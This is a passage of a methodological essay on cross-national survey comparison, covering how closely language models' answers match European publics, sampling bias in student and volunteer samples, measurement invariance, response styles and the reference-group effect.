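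The largest gap was between countries. Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, 0.09 apart. On average, Swedes' answers were closer to the models' than Bulgarians' were by about half a step on a six-point question, or one step on a question scored from 0 to 10.

Demographic composition could explain much of this. Sweden is richer than Bulgaria and historically Protestant, while Bulgaria is mostly Orthodox. But the gap between religions could partly be a gap between countries, since many of Europe's Protestants live in the Nordic countries, where alignment is high for other groups too. The raw figures can't separate the effect of religion from the effect of country.

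Wightman and colleagues therefore reweighted every country to match the demographic composition of the whole sample. They trained a model to predict which country each person lived in from the 15 demographic variables, and used its estimates as propensity scores. The model's top prediction among the 30 countries was correct for 35 per cent of people, so the countries clearly differed in demographic composition.

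People who are unusual for their country can receive very large weights. A propensity score of 0.001 gives a weight of 1,000, so one atypical Bulgarian could count as much as hundreds of typical ones. To limit this, the team raised every score below 0.01 to 0.01, which affected 4.6 per cent of respondents.

Reweighting barely narrowed the gaps between countries. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The reduction ranged from about 1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 15 per cent for Mistral Large, and for six of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. The countries stayed in broadly the same order, although results for individual countries were less certain. Israel, for example, started about 0.02 below the average. It moved close to the average when the team capped extreme weights, but stayed near its original position when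 they dropped the people with those weights instead.

The main weakness of this test is that it didn't fully adjust for religion. Reweighting made the countries more alike on all 15 variables, but noticeable differences in religious denomination remained. This is probably because some denominations have very few members in some countries, and reweighting can't replace people who are missing from a sample. Religion also had the widest gap in alignment of any demographic variable, so it may explain more of the difference between countries than the results suggest.

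A country could shape its people's values through several of the 15 variables, such as education and religiosity. If reweighting had eliminated the gaps, researchers couldn't have told whether it had removed a confound or part of the countries' influence. The gaps hardly changed, so this problem matters less here, unless several demographic influences cancelled each other out.

### Why the Schwartz items give a different answer

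Wightman and colleagues also measured how well country and demographics predict an individual's alignment score. Country alone explained from 7.3 per cent (Mistral Large) to 27.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in scores. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 demographic variables combined, or more. Together, country and demographics explained from 27.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7), so each added information the other lacked.

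These shares are mostly higher than those in Fischer and Schwartz's study of values, probably because an alignment score averages dozens of answers and the questions cover topics on which countries differ widely.

Letting the effects of demographics vary by country improved the predictions only moderately. Higher income, for example, seems to go with closer alignment similarly across Europe. So the problem in the worked example, where the standardised gap depended on the chosen share of graduates, is probably small in this study.

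When the team used only the 21 Schwartz items, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. It also explained less relative to demographics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country remained much more informative than all the demographic variables.

The difference probably comes from the topics of the questions. The full set includes opinions on gender equality, homosexuality and climate change. Wightman and colleagues suggest these opinions may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media. The Schwartz items cover abstract values, on which countries tend to differ less.

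Neither set of questions is the correct one. With only the Schwartz items, two people could seem equally close to a model even if they disagreed about most practical questions. With the full set, a model could seem closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians because it favours policies popular in Sweden, even if the two groups have similar basic values.

The scores also partly reflect how people and models use answer scales. Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so such a model can score well without resembling any particular group. It will also seem closer to people who avoid extreme answers. To check this, Wightman and colleagues calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Its scores were higher for some groups than for others, but this pattern did not explain the main findings.

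Reporting only majority answers hides how much some models varied. When the team resampled DeepSeek V4's replies, its most common answer changed at least once for 23 of 45 questions. The team also used only one wording for each question and prompted only in English, so the same models might answer differently in Bulgarian.

### Students, online panels and volunteers

The European Social Survey selects people at random, so reweighting its data mainly adjusts for real differences between populations. Many international studies instead recruit whoever is easy to reach, and these people may not be typical of their country.

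Researchers often sample students, partly because this keeps education similar across countries. This works only if students differ from their compatriots in the same way everywhere. Hanel and Vione tested this in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* (2016), using wave 6 of the World Values Survey. They compared 6,352 students with 78,385 other people in 59 countries on seven attitudes, and also on five personality traits in 25 of those countries.

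The gap between students and the general public varied in size and direction. Most differences were below half a standard deviation, but some reached 0.8. Students described themselves as less conscientious than the general public in Brazil, China and Germany, but as more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan.

Averaged across 59 countries, the differences between students and the public were mostly close to zero. But differences that cancel out in that average can add up when a researcher compares two countries. If students score 0.3 standard deviations above the public in one country and 0.3 below it in another, the students will differ by 0.6 even if the public scores the same in both countries.

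Students were often a good substitute for the public. Of 537 comparisons between the two groups, 322 favoured no difference, 175 favoured a difference and 40 were inconclusive. But which countries and questions allow the substitution is hard to predict. Hanel and Vione tried to predict the gaps from how much each country values individual autonomy or attachment to the group, but found the expected pattern only for attitudes towards dishonest behaviour.

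The study included only about 106 students per country on average and measured each personality trait with just two items. Its students happened to be in national surveys, whereas researchers often recruit psychology students at a single university, who could differ from the public in other ways.

Adjusting for age may not make a student sample representative. Wild, Kyröläinen and Kuperman (2022), in *How representative are student convenience samples?*, compared the literacy of students and other people in 32 countries. The median gap was 0.56 standard deviations between students and the general population aged 16 to 65, and 0.55 between students and non-students aged 16 to 25. Literacy is a skill rather than a value, but the result shows that students can differ from the public for reasons other than age.

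Researchers can reweight a sample of students or volunteers to match a country's population, a method called poststratification. According to *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, this requires that, among people with the same measured characteristics, being in the sample is unrelated to the answer a person would give. For example, 30-year-old graduates who volunteer would have to be similar, in the values studied, to 30-year-old graduates who don't. Researchers can't verify this from the sample alone, because it contains no answers from people outside it.

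Suppose that 95 per cent of adults in one country use the internet but only 40 per cent do in another. An online panel, a group of people who have signed up to take surveys, could include almost any kind of adult in the first country but would miss most adults in the second. Weighting by age and education would help only if offline adults have the same values as internet users of the same age and education.

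Volunteers for a website can be even less typical. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The preference for sparing younger people over older ones was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere, which could reflect a cultural difference in respect for the elderly.

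But visitors chose to take part, and those who gave their details were mostly university-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Such men make up a larger share of the population in some countries than in others, and people who enjoy online moral puzzles may differ from others in their country in ways that no one measured. The huge number of decisions makes random error very small but doesn't reduce this bias.

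Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, raises a similar problem. The company invited everyone with an account on its AI assistant, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, using 70 languages. The interviews covered hopes and fears about AI rather than values in general. Participants selected themselves twice, first by using Claude and then by accepting the invitation.

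Anthropic classed 36 per cent of interviewees in Western Europe as negative about AI, compared with 24 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The company gave several possible explanations, including that its users are probably early adopters who are more excited about new technology, and that AI may not yet have visibly affected work in poorer regions.

Self-selection could produce a regional gap even if the two populations had the same views. Suppose half the adults in each of two countries are enthusiastic about AI. If enthusiasts are 1.5 times as likely as others to use Claude and accept an interview in the first country, they will make up 60 per cent of its interviewees. If they are three times as likely in the second country, where Claude is less common, they will make up 75 per cent. The resulting 15-point gap is larger than the actual gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Moderate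 differences in who volunteers would therefore be enough to produce the actual gap, although this example doesn't show that they caused it.

North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 of the interviews, nearly half the total, so they have a large influence on the overall figure of 33 per cent negative. Giving all twelve regions equal weight lowers that figure only to about 31 per cent. The more serious uncertainty is how interviewees differ from other people in their own region, which we can't measure from the interviews or correct by reweighting the regions.

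A restricted sample can be the right one. Joseph Bulbulia, of Victoria University of Wellington, favours sampling beyond WEIRD societies but points out that some questions concern only certain people. A study of care for the elderly, for example, should not recruit young children. If Anthropic wants to know what Claude users hope for, it makes sense to interview only users, although those who accept an invitation may still differ from those who ignore it. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a statement that 67 per cent of "people" worldwide view AI positively, changing "people" to "interviewees".

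Researchers who want to draw conclusions about whole countries can add a few questions from a random-sample survey, such as the World Values Survey, to their own questionnaire and compare their volunteers' answers with the survey's results for each country. If volunteers in one country are close to the national average but those in another are far from it, the two samples are not equally representative. Close agreement on the shared questions is reassuring, but volunteers could still be unusual on the other questions.

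## Are different answers evidence of different values?

People in two countries can answer a survey question differently even if they hold the same values and both samples are representative. The wording may be stronger in one language, people in one country may avoid the ends of the scale, or those in one country may compare themselves with more traditional neighbours. Researchers look for such problems using a model of how a value affects people's answers.

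### From a value to an answer

The usual model is

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much something, such as tradition, matters to the person, and nobody can observe it directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose value is zero, and it depends on things like how strong the wording is. The error covers everything else, such as a misread word, and averages out over many people.

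Take two countries that use a six-point scale on which higher answers mean that tradition is more important. The average value is 5 units in both, and the loading is 0.5 in both. But the intercept is 1.5 in the first country and 2 in the second, perhaps because translators there chose a milder word for "important". The average answers are then

- first country: 1.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.0
- second country: 2.0 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5

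A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would conclude that the second country's average value is one unit higher. Surveying more people would only make the researcher more confident of a difference that doesn't exist.

Unequal loadings can also make the same effect look larger in one country than in another. Suppose both intercepts are 1.5, but the loading is 0.5 in the first country and 0.7 in the second. If each decade of age raises the value by 0.4 units in both countries, answers rise by 0.20 points per decade in the first and 0.28 in the second. Age seems to matter 40 per cent more in the second country, although its effect on the value is the same.

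Measurement invariance rules out these differences, and it has several levels. The table follows the definitions in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the value | No numerical results |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as the effect of age on the value |
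| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Relationships and averages |

Metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships because a higher intercept adds the same amount to everyone's answer in a country. That amount cancels out when a researcher compares older and younger people there, but not when she compares that country's average with another's.

### What an invariance test can detect

With only one item, researchers can't tell whether a half-point gap comes from the value or the intercept, so they need several items that reflect the same value. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of attitudes to immigration, measured by asking whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. If people in one country favour immigration more, they should score higher on all three items, in proportion to the loadings. If they score higher only on support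 for new arrivals, the cause is more likely to be something specific to that item, such as a more generous welfare system.

The most common test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too. If the fit gets much worse at any step, they reject that level of invariance. In large samples even trivial differences are statistically significant, so many researchers instead accept the stricter model if the comparative fit index (maximum 1) falls by no more than about 0.01.

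Leitgöb and colleagues report that surveys rarely achieve full invariance, and they cite a 2014 review that found very few comparative studies had tested for it. But a failed test doesn't always mean a comparison is badly wrong. If one of ten equally weighted items has an intercept half a point too high, the overall score rises by only 0.05 points.

Passing the test can also be misleading. If all three immigration items have the same loading and all three intercepts are half a point higher in one country, the answers will look the same as if people there were more favourable to immigration, so the test will not detect a problem. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) examined whether a test could detect a known lack of comparability in the European Social Survey, and concluded that measurement invariance does not guarantee that a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere.

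The standard test also doesn't identify the causes of the differences it detects. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests this may be one reason so few researchers use it. A team that learns only that the intercepts differ can't tell whether to correct a translation, adjust for a response style or investigate a real cultural difference.

### Response styles, translation and interview language

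Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content, raises the intercept of every item on which agreement counts towards the value. A balanced questionnaire offsets this by including items on which agreement counts against the value. If acquiescence adds 0.4 points to every answer, it raises the tradition score on "we should keep old customs" and lowers it by the same amount on "old customs hold people back". The Schwartz items in the European Social Survey can't offset acquiescence this way, because every item describes someone who holds the value in question.

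Acquiescence can make a scale fail an invariance test even if people everywhere understand its items the same way. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023), a simulation study, argues that when acquiescence is the only cause, researchers should add it to the model instead of worrying that the scale isn't equivalent.

Some people tend to choose answers near the ends of a scale, and others near the middle. Suppose people in one country move each answer halfway towards 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. An average of 5 becomes 4.5, an average of 3 becomes 3.5, and an average of 4 stays the same. Popular statements therefore look less popular, and unpopular ones look more popular.

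In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) measured these habits among 944 high school students in Sendai, Japan; 1,357 in Taipei; 687 in Edmonton and Calgary, Canada; and 2,174 in the Minneapolis area and Fairfax County in the United States. The students answered 57 items on seven-point scales. Students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and students in the United States chose the extremes more often than the other three groups.

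The differences were small and generally didn't change how the groups' average answers to the items compared. This is reassuring, as is Fischer and Schwartz's finding that response styles didn't explain their results. But the study covered only teenagers in Taiwan and three East Asian and North American countries, and it didn't test some habits that could matter, such as acquiescence.

Within each of the four groups, students who endorsed individualism more strongly also chose the extreme answers more often and the midpoint less often. Response style may therefore partly express values, since someone who prizes having their own opinion may also be more willing to state it strongly. If so, correcting statistically for response style could remove some of the difference in values that the researcher wanted to measure.

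Translation can change both parameters. If a translator turns "important" into "essential", fewer people will agree and the intercept will fall. If the local word for "tradition" mostly suggests festivals and costumes, people's answers will depend less on their attachment to inherited customs, so the loading will fall. Even a skilled translator may have to choose between these problems when a language has no exact equivalent.

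The language of the interview can also vary within a country. A gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss respondents, for example, could reflect differences between the two communities or between the two questionnaires. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning bilingual people to one language or the other. If the two groups differ, the language affected their answers, either through the wording or by bringing different people and social norms to mind. But bilinguals may react to a questionnaire differently from people who speak only one of the languages.

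Another way to find the cause is to ask respondents what they were thinking of when they answered. Leitgöb and colleagues describe web probing, which adds such follow-up questions to online surveys. If people in one country mention church and people in another mention folk dancing, researchers learn that the two groups had different things in mind, which they couldn't have learned from the fit statistics.

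### Judging oneself against the neighbours

A man who is 175 cm tall may call himself tall in a country where the average man is 173 cm, while a man who is 180 cm tall may call himself short where the average is 183 cm. Their answers would reverse the order of their heights. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) argues that people also compare themselves with those around them when they rate their values and personalities on a Likert scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The paper calls the resulting distortion the reference-group effect.

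Many scholars believe that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning that they give more weight to their group's goals and less to their own. But of 76 published comparisons using questionnaire scales, 42 went in that direction and 34 went the other way, which is no better than chance.

In their first study, Heine and colleagues asked 14 specialists on Japan, from fields such as history and literature, whether each of the 23 items in a questionnaire on independence and interdependence was more typical of Japanese people or North Americans. A majority gave the expected answer for every item. The specialists were almost unanimous on 16 items, which the team used in its other studies. But specialists can share a stereotype, so their agreement doesn't prove that the difference is real.

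The second study varied the group that people compared themselves with. The participants were 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person completed the questionnaire three times, once in its normal form, once comparing themselves with most Japanese people, and once with most North Americans.

With the normal form, the Canadians scored higher on independence, as expected, but the groups did not differ significantly on interdependence. The expected contrast appeared clearly when people compared themselves with people in the other country, and its effect size rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The contrast reversed when they compared themselves with their compatriots. The reversal makes sense because Japanese people who study in Canada are probably more independent than most people in Japan, and Canadians who move to Japan may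 be less independent than most Canadians.

Participants might have relied on stereotypes when the questionnaire named another country. The third study avoided this by reanalysing questionnaires that mentioned no comparison group. It covered 679 Canadians of European descent, 485 Canadians of Asian descent, 124 Japanese people who had spent time in a Western country and 427 who had not. Heine and colleagues reasoned that people living in the same country judge themselves by similar standards, so real differences between them should be easier to see.

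The results within each country fitted the common view. European Canadians were more independent and less interdependent than Asian Canadians, and so were Japanese people who had lived in the West compared with those who hadn't. The comparison between countries did not fit, since Canadians scored higher than Japanese people on both independence and interdependence. All of these effects were small.

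Midpoint answering in Japan could help explain why Canadians scored higher on both scales. It would shrink the contrast between independence and interdependence but not eliminate it, so it doesn't fully explain the third study. It explains even less of the second study, in which the same people gave different answers when the comparison changed. That study is the strongest evidence that comparisons affect these ratings, although it doesn't show how much people rely on comparisons in an ordinary survey.

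We can add the reference-group effect to the measurement model by supposing that people subtract a fraction *c* of their country's average before they answer:

answer = intercept + loading × (value − *c* × country's average value) + error

If *c* is 0, people ignore their neighbours when they answer. If *c* is 1, every country has the same average answer, however much their values differ. Values in between shrink the gaps between countries' averages, so a *c* of 0.5 halves them. The gaps reverse only if people overcorrect, which means *c* is above 1. An invariance test can't detect the effect if *c* is the same for every item, because the data then look like data from countries whose values differ less.

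### Does the effect extend to every rating scale?

A later preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, tests the idea by comparing people's ratings of their own social and economic status with an outside measure, their country's GDP per person, in three large international datasets. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should be about the same in rich and poor countries. Instead, people in richer countries rated themselves higher, and the correlation was strong. The preprint concludes that most people give labels such as "middle class" the same absolute meaning everywhere.

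This is good evidence against the extreme version of the effect, in which *c* is 1. But a correlation can't rule out a weaker version. Suppose three countries have true averages of 2, 5 and 8, and *c* is 0.6. After the adjustment, the averages are 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2, which correlate perfectly with the true ones even though every gap is 60 per cent smaller. Heine and colleagues also expected some differences between countries to survive, because they regard comparison with others as only one of several ways people judge themselves.

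There are reasons for and against expecting the result to carry over to values. Social status is relative, so we might expect people to compare themselves with their neighbours more on this question than on most others. If they look beyond their neighbours even here, they may also do so when they rate the importance of tradition.

People know much more about foreign wealth than about foreign values. Someone in a poor country can see foreign houses and cars on television, but it is harder to see how much the average Canadian defers to her parents. Delhey and Kohler (2005), who studied life satisfaction in Europe, found that more people seem to have a national frame of reference than an international one. Among those who had some idea of how people live in other countries, comparisons across borders affected satisfaction. Few people know enough about foreign values to make such comparisons.

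Differences in wealth between countries are also so large that they would still be visible if halved. The difference in interdependence between Japan and Canada may be much smaller, and a similar reduction could make it too small to detect given other errors. So the preprint gives some reason to trust the order of countries that are far apart on a value, but less reason to trust the size of the gap or the order of countries that are close together.

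Heine and colleagues expect local standards to affect answers to some questions less than others. People may judge their satisfaction with life mostly by introspection, and questions about concrete behaviour, such as how often someone prays, leave less room for interpretation by a local standard. Such standards can more easily affect answers to the Schwartz items, because respondents have to decide how much resemblance counts as "very much like me".

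### Must a scale be invariant?

Alemán and Woods (2016) applied invariance tests to value scales from the World Values Survey and found that the scales were not comparable across countries outside a group of rich democracies. This seriously challenged research using the survey, including Inglehart and Welzel's work on self-expression values. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Inglehart and Welzel replied that researchers should judge a scale mainly by how it relates to other variables, not by how well its items correlate with one another.

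They used the example of emancipative values, an index that Welzel developed from self-expression values. They argued that the index's items may not correlate at all among individuals in a country, yet the country averages can still correlate strongly with other national characteristics. In their view, those correlations between countries show whether an index corresponds to anything real.

The disagreement is partly about what an index is. In a reflective measure, the value causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the items make up the thing measured, so they need not correlate. Bratt gives the example of total alcohol consumption, which is meaningful even though beer drinkers may drink little wine. The invariance tests in this dispute assume a reflective measure.

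In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, the sociologist Maksim Rudnev (2016) objects that a formative index can hide what people think. Rudnev considers an index that combines tolerance of homosexuality with the importance of teaching children independence. A score of 0.5 could mean high tolerance with little emphasis on independence, the reverse, or a moderate level of both. It isn't clear why one should compensate for the other.

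In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), published by Rudnev, Welzel argues that different mixtures of answers are interchangeable if they lead to the same outcomes. If countries with a score of 0.5 support democracy equally strongly whichever item produced the score, the index is equivalent for that purpose. This may be enough for predicting support for democracy, but it doesn't show that people in two countries with the same score hold the same values, since one population may be tolerant and the other not.

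Welzel also relies on averaging to cancel errors that vary randomly from person to person. But the half-point gap in the worked example came from a milder translation, which affects everyone in the country, so averaging 1,000 answers doesn't remove it.

### The argument from the ends of the scale

In 2021, Welzel and three colleagues made the more technical argument that failed tests often result from arithmetic. Welzel's *Measurement Equivalence?* explains that items can't correlate as strongly when a country's averages are close to the end of a closed scale, because answers have less room to vary.

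For example, if 45 per cent of people in one country say yes to one yes-or-no question and 60 per cent say yes to another, the correlation between their answers can be at most 0.74. It reaches that level when everyone who says yes to the first question also says yes to the second. If the figures in another country are 80 and 95 per cent, the correlation can be at most 0.46, although the gap is still 15 percentage points. A test could therefore find that the answers are less strongly correlated in the second country even if people in both countries understand the questions in exactly the same way.

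*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) replies that this overlooks factor models designed for ordered answers. These models assume that each person has an underlying attitude to each question, on a continuous scale, and says yes when that attitude passes a threshold. If everyone's attitude to both questions becomes more favourable by the same amount, more people pass the thresholds, but the correlation between the underlying attitudes stays the same and the model can recover it.

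This solves the arithmetic problem in principle, but it assumes that the underlying attitudes follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and it needs enough people on both sides of each threshold. If 95 per cent of 1,000 respondents say yes, the estimate depends heavily on the 50 who say no. So Welzel and colleagues give a good reason to distrust simple tests in countries where nearly everyone agrees, but they don't show that any particular failed test was an artefact.

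Meuleman and colleagues also say that Welzel's group gave too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative. They object to replacing invariance tests with links to other variables, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, add that a biased score can still relate to other variables exactly as a theory predicts. They support this with earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations and data from the World Values Survey. For example, if people in poorer countries were more likely to agree with any statement, their agreement with statements in favour of obedience would correlate with poverty, even if people in rich and poor countries valued obedience equally. A researcher who expected poverty to encourage obedience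 would take this correlation as evidence that the scale works.

In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert respond to both groups. They say they have shown, with a mathematical proof and real data, that differences between group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They add that this non-invariance didn't make the index of emancipative values worse at explaining and predicting other variables. This defends the index as a predictor, but it doesn't answer the objection from Fischer and colleagues that bias could contribute to the index's predictive success.

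Each side therefore needs assumptions that survey answers alone can't establish. Those who rely on invariance tests must assume that the value causes the answers and that no distortion affects all the items alike. Those who rely on links between scores and outside outcomes must assume that the value is related to those outcomes in the same way in every country, and that no bias affects both the scores and the outcomes.

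Recent critics still question whether invariance tests should be compulsory. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that groups can be comparable without invariance, although Bratt notes that they still consider the tests useful for understanding data quality. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) says that invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. Part of its argument is that psychologists developed the tests to make the selection of students and employees fair, so they treated group differences as a nuisance, whereas researchers who compare societies want to study those differences. That is a good reason not to discard every item that works differently abroad, but a mistranslated item causes problems for both purposes.

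The choice of scoring method sometimes makes little difference in practice. Bratt analysed answers to questions about trust in other people and in political institutions from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey, across 39 countries and 11 rounds. Simple country averages were almost identical to scores from a model that allowed for some non-invariance, though the averages can make results look more certain than they are. The comparison covers only trust in Europe, and a distortion that affects every question would bias both kinds of score.

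The team comparing AI researchers with the public can use a non-invariant score to predict, for example, which group is more likely to support a policy, provided the prediction works in both groups. But to claim that the researchers care less about tradition, the team needs evidence that the items work similarly for both groups. A similar question arises when the team compares people with a language model.

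### Remedies and what they assume

A simple remedy is centring, or subtracting each person's average answer across all the values from their answer for each value. If someone gives tradition a 5 and averages 4.5 overall, their centred score for tradition is +0.5. Someone who answers every question one point lower has the same centred score, so centring removes any habit that shifts all of a person's answers equally. It doesn't correct an intercept that differs for only one item.

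Centring assumes that everyone cares equally about values overall, and that a higher average reflects only how people use the scale. If one population really does care more about everything, centring removes that difference. It can also create false differences. Suppose two countries give the same average answers on nine of ten values, but the second cares more about tradition and scores it one point higher. The second country's overall average is then 0.1 points higher. Centring therefore shrinks the tradition gap to 0.9 points and makes the second country seem to care 0.1 points less about each of the other nine values.

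In a forced-choice question, people choose which of two things matters more to them. They can't agree with both options or choose the middle, so this format eliminates acquiescence and midpoint answering. But the answers show only people's priorities, so someone who cares a lot about both tradition and achievement may answer the same way as someone who barely cares about either. The choice also depends on the options offered, as in the experiment where replacing the option about rising prices with one about jobs changed how many people counted as materialists.

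Heine and colleagues favour forced choices with concrete, objective options, which earlier research had found to make comparisons between groups more valid. People rely less on a local standard when asked whether they would turn down a promotion to live near their parents than when asked whether family is "very important". But the answer covers only one situation, which may not mean the same thing everywhere. For example, turning down a promotion is a much greater sacrifice in a country without a public pension.

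Anchoring vignettes measure the local standard directly. Respondents rate themselves and an invented person, such as Maria, who attends church at Easter and follows some family customs. Suppose a Dutch man and a Cypriot woman both give themselves 4 out of 6 for tradition, but he gives Maria a 5 and she gives her a 3. He considers himself less traditional than Maria and she considers herself more traditional, so they differ even though they gave themselves the same rating.

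This method needs two assumptions. First, people must rate Maria by the same standard they use for themselves, which they may not do if they are more modest about themselves or more forgiving of others. Second, people in both countries must picture Maria in the same way. If going to church at Easter is an ordinary social occasion in Cyprus but a sign of strong faith in the Netherlands, the two respondents haven't rated the same person. Vignettes also need translation, and they take up interview time because one vignette can only place a person above, at or below a single point, so finer comparisons need several.

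Researchers can sometimes avoid comparing averages by putting people in each country in two situations and comparing how much their behaviour changes. Heine and colleagues describe an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper in which children from different cultural groups worked on a task. The groups persisted equally when the children or the experimenter chose the task, but differed greatly when the children thought their mothers had chosen it. A general difference in enthusiasm for the task couldn't explain this, because it would have appeared in every condition. With rating scales, this design removes the effect of different intercepts but still requires similar loadings.

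For existing surveys, researchers often rely on partial invariance, which allows some items to differ. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a common minimum of two items per value with equal loadings and intercepts across countries. If two countries differ by half a point on one item and not at all on two others, a researcher would treat the first item as biased and conclude that the values are the same.

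But the same data would arise if the values really differed and the two other items were biased in the opposite direction. Partial invariance therefore assumes that the researcher has chosen the right items to trust. Simulation studies have reached different conclusions about how well it works, though a detailed one from 2019 found it sufficient under various conditions. It helps little with Schwartz's ten values in the European Social Survey, because most of them are measured by only two of the survey's 21 value items.

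Approximate invariance instead allows small differences in every loading and intercept. In the Bayesian version, the researcher specifies in advance how large these differences are likely to be. A variance of 0.01, for example, means that about 95 per cent of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. The method works best when the differences are small and cancel out. If one country's intercept is far from the others, the method pulls it towards the average and biases the comparison.

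The alignment method instead assumes that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across countries but a few may differ a lot. It searches for the set of country averages that leaves the fewest large differences in these parameters. Its developers originally suggested that it was reliable if up to about 20 per cent of them differed between countries.

Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, tried these methods on World Values Survey data from 60 countries. Respondents had rated, from 1 to 10, how essential various things are to democracy. Three items covered liberal ideas: free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. Three covered authoritarian ones: religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army taking over from an incompetent government, and people obeying their rulers.

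The authoritarian items failed even the test of configural invariance, and some of their loadings changed sign between countries. Sokolov, who had earlier criticised Welzel's arguments, defended this scale as a formative measure, whose items need not correlate. Someone who considers army rule democratic may not think the same of religious rule, but either belief is a misunderstanding of democracy. The liberal items fitted a reflective measure better, but they failed the standard test for comparing averages, and the Bayesian method didn't solve the problem.

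The alignment method gave a more hopeful result for the liberal items. Depending on the item, 37 to 55 per cent of countries had an unusual intercept, well above the suggested limit. But when Sokolov simulated data using the estimated values as the truth, the method recovered the countries' averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98. This shows that the method is precise if its estimates are roughly right, but not whether they are, because the simulation was based on them.

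The aligned averages also correlated strongly with simple averages of the three items, but some countries ranked noticeably differently under the two methods. A strong overall correlation is therefore not enough to justify a claim about two particular countries. If the Netherlands scored above Cyprus on the simple averages but below it after alignment, a researcher would need to find out which items caused the reversal before saying which country's people hold the value more strongly.

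## What is gained and lost by sampling one country?

A team comparing AI researchers with the public can keep national differences out of the comparison by surveying people in only one country. A gap between the two groups is then easier to interpret, but it may be smaller or even reversed in other countries.

### A gap that appears only within countries

Suppose the team asks 200 AI researchers how important it is to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Half live in the United States and average 6, and the other half live elsewhere and average 4. The US public averages 5, and the public in the other countries averages 3.

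| | United States | Elsewhere | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Public | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gap | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Researchers in this example score one point higher than the public wherever they live, but the team will miss the difference if it has surveyed only the US public. Half of its researchers live in countries where everyone tends to score two points lower than in the US, which pulls the researchers' overall average down by a point, to 5. The US public also averages 5, so the team will conclude that the groups don't differ.

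If the team restricts both groups to US residents, it compares 6 with 5 and can see the gap. It could also see the gap by adding members of the public from the other countries and comparing 5 with 4, but this requires new surveys abroad.

Now suppose that researchers outside the United States average 2 instead of 4, one point below their own public. The US comparison still shows researchers one point higher, and the team cannot tell from the US data that the gap reverses elsewhere. The average gap across the two halves is zero. Comparing all the researchers with the US public would be even more misleading. The researchers' overall average is now 4, so they would seem less keen on risk than the US public, although the half who live in the United States are keener.

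### Gains and losses

Surveying one country can let everyone answer the same questionnaire without translation. It also gives questions about institutions the same meaning for everyone, whereas an American and a Swede who rate their confidence in the government are judging different governments. The survey team can also weight its public sample to a single census. If people judge themselves against their neighbours, the surveyed researchers and the public have roughly the same neighbours, although researchers may compare themselves mainly with colleagues.

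The most obvious loss is sample size. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and each group has 200 people, the standard error of the gap is

√(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.20

Dropping everyone outside the United States might leave 100 people in each group, which would raise the standard error to 0.28. A true gap of one point would still be clear, at 3.5 standard errors. But a gap of half a point would fall from 2.5 standard errors to 1.8, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team can avoid this by planning the restriction in advance and recruiting 200 US residents for each group.

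A larger sample from one country can't restore the range of values found across countries. The loss of range is small for most basic values, but countries differ more on sexuality, and there the standard deviation within a typical country is about 17 per cent smaller than in the whole international sample. Some views may also become too rare to study, such as opposition to divorce in a country where almost everyone accepts it.

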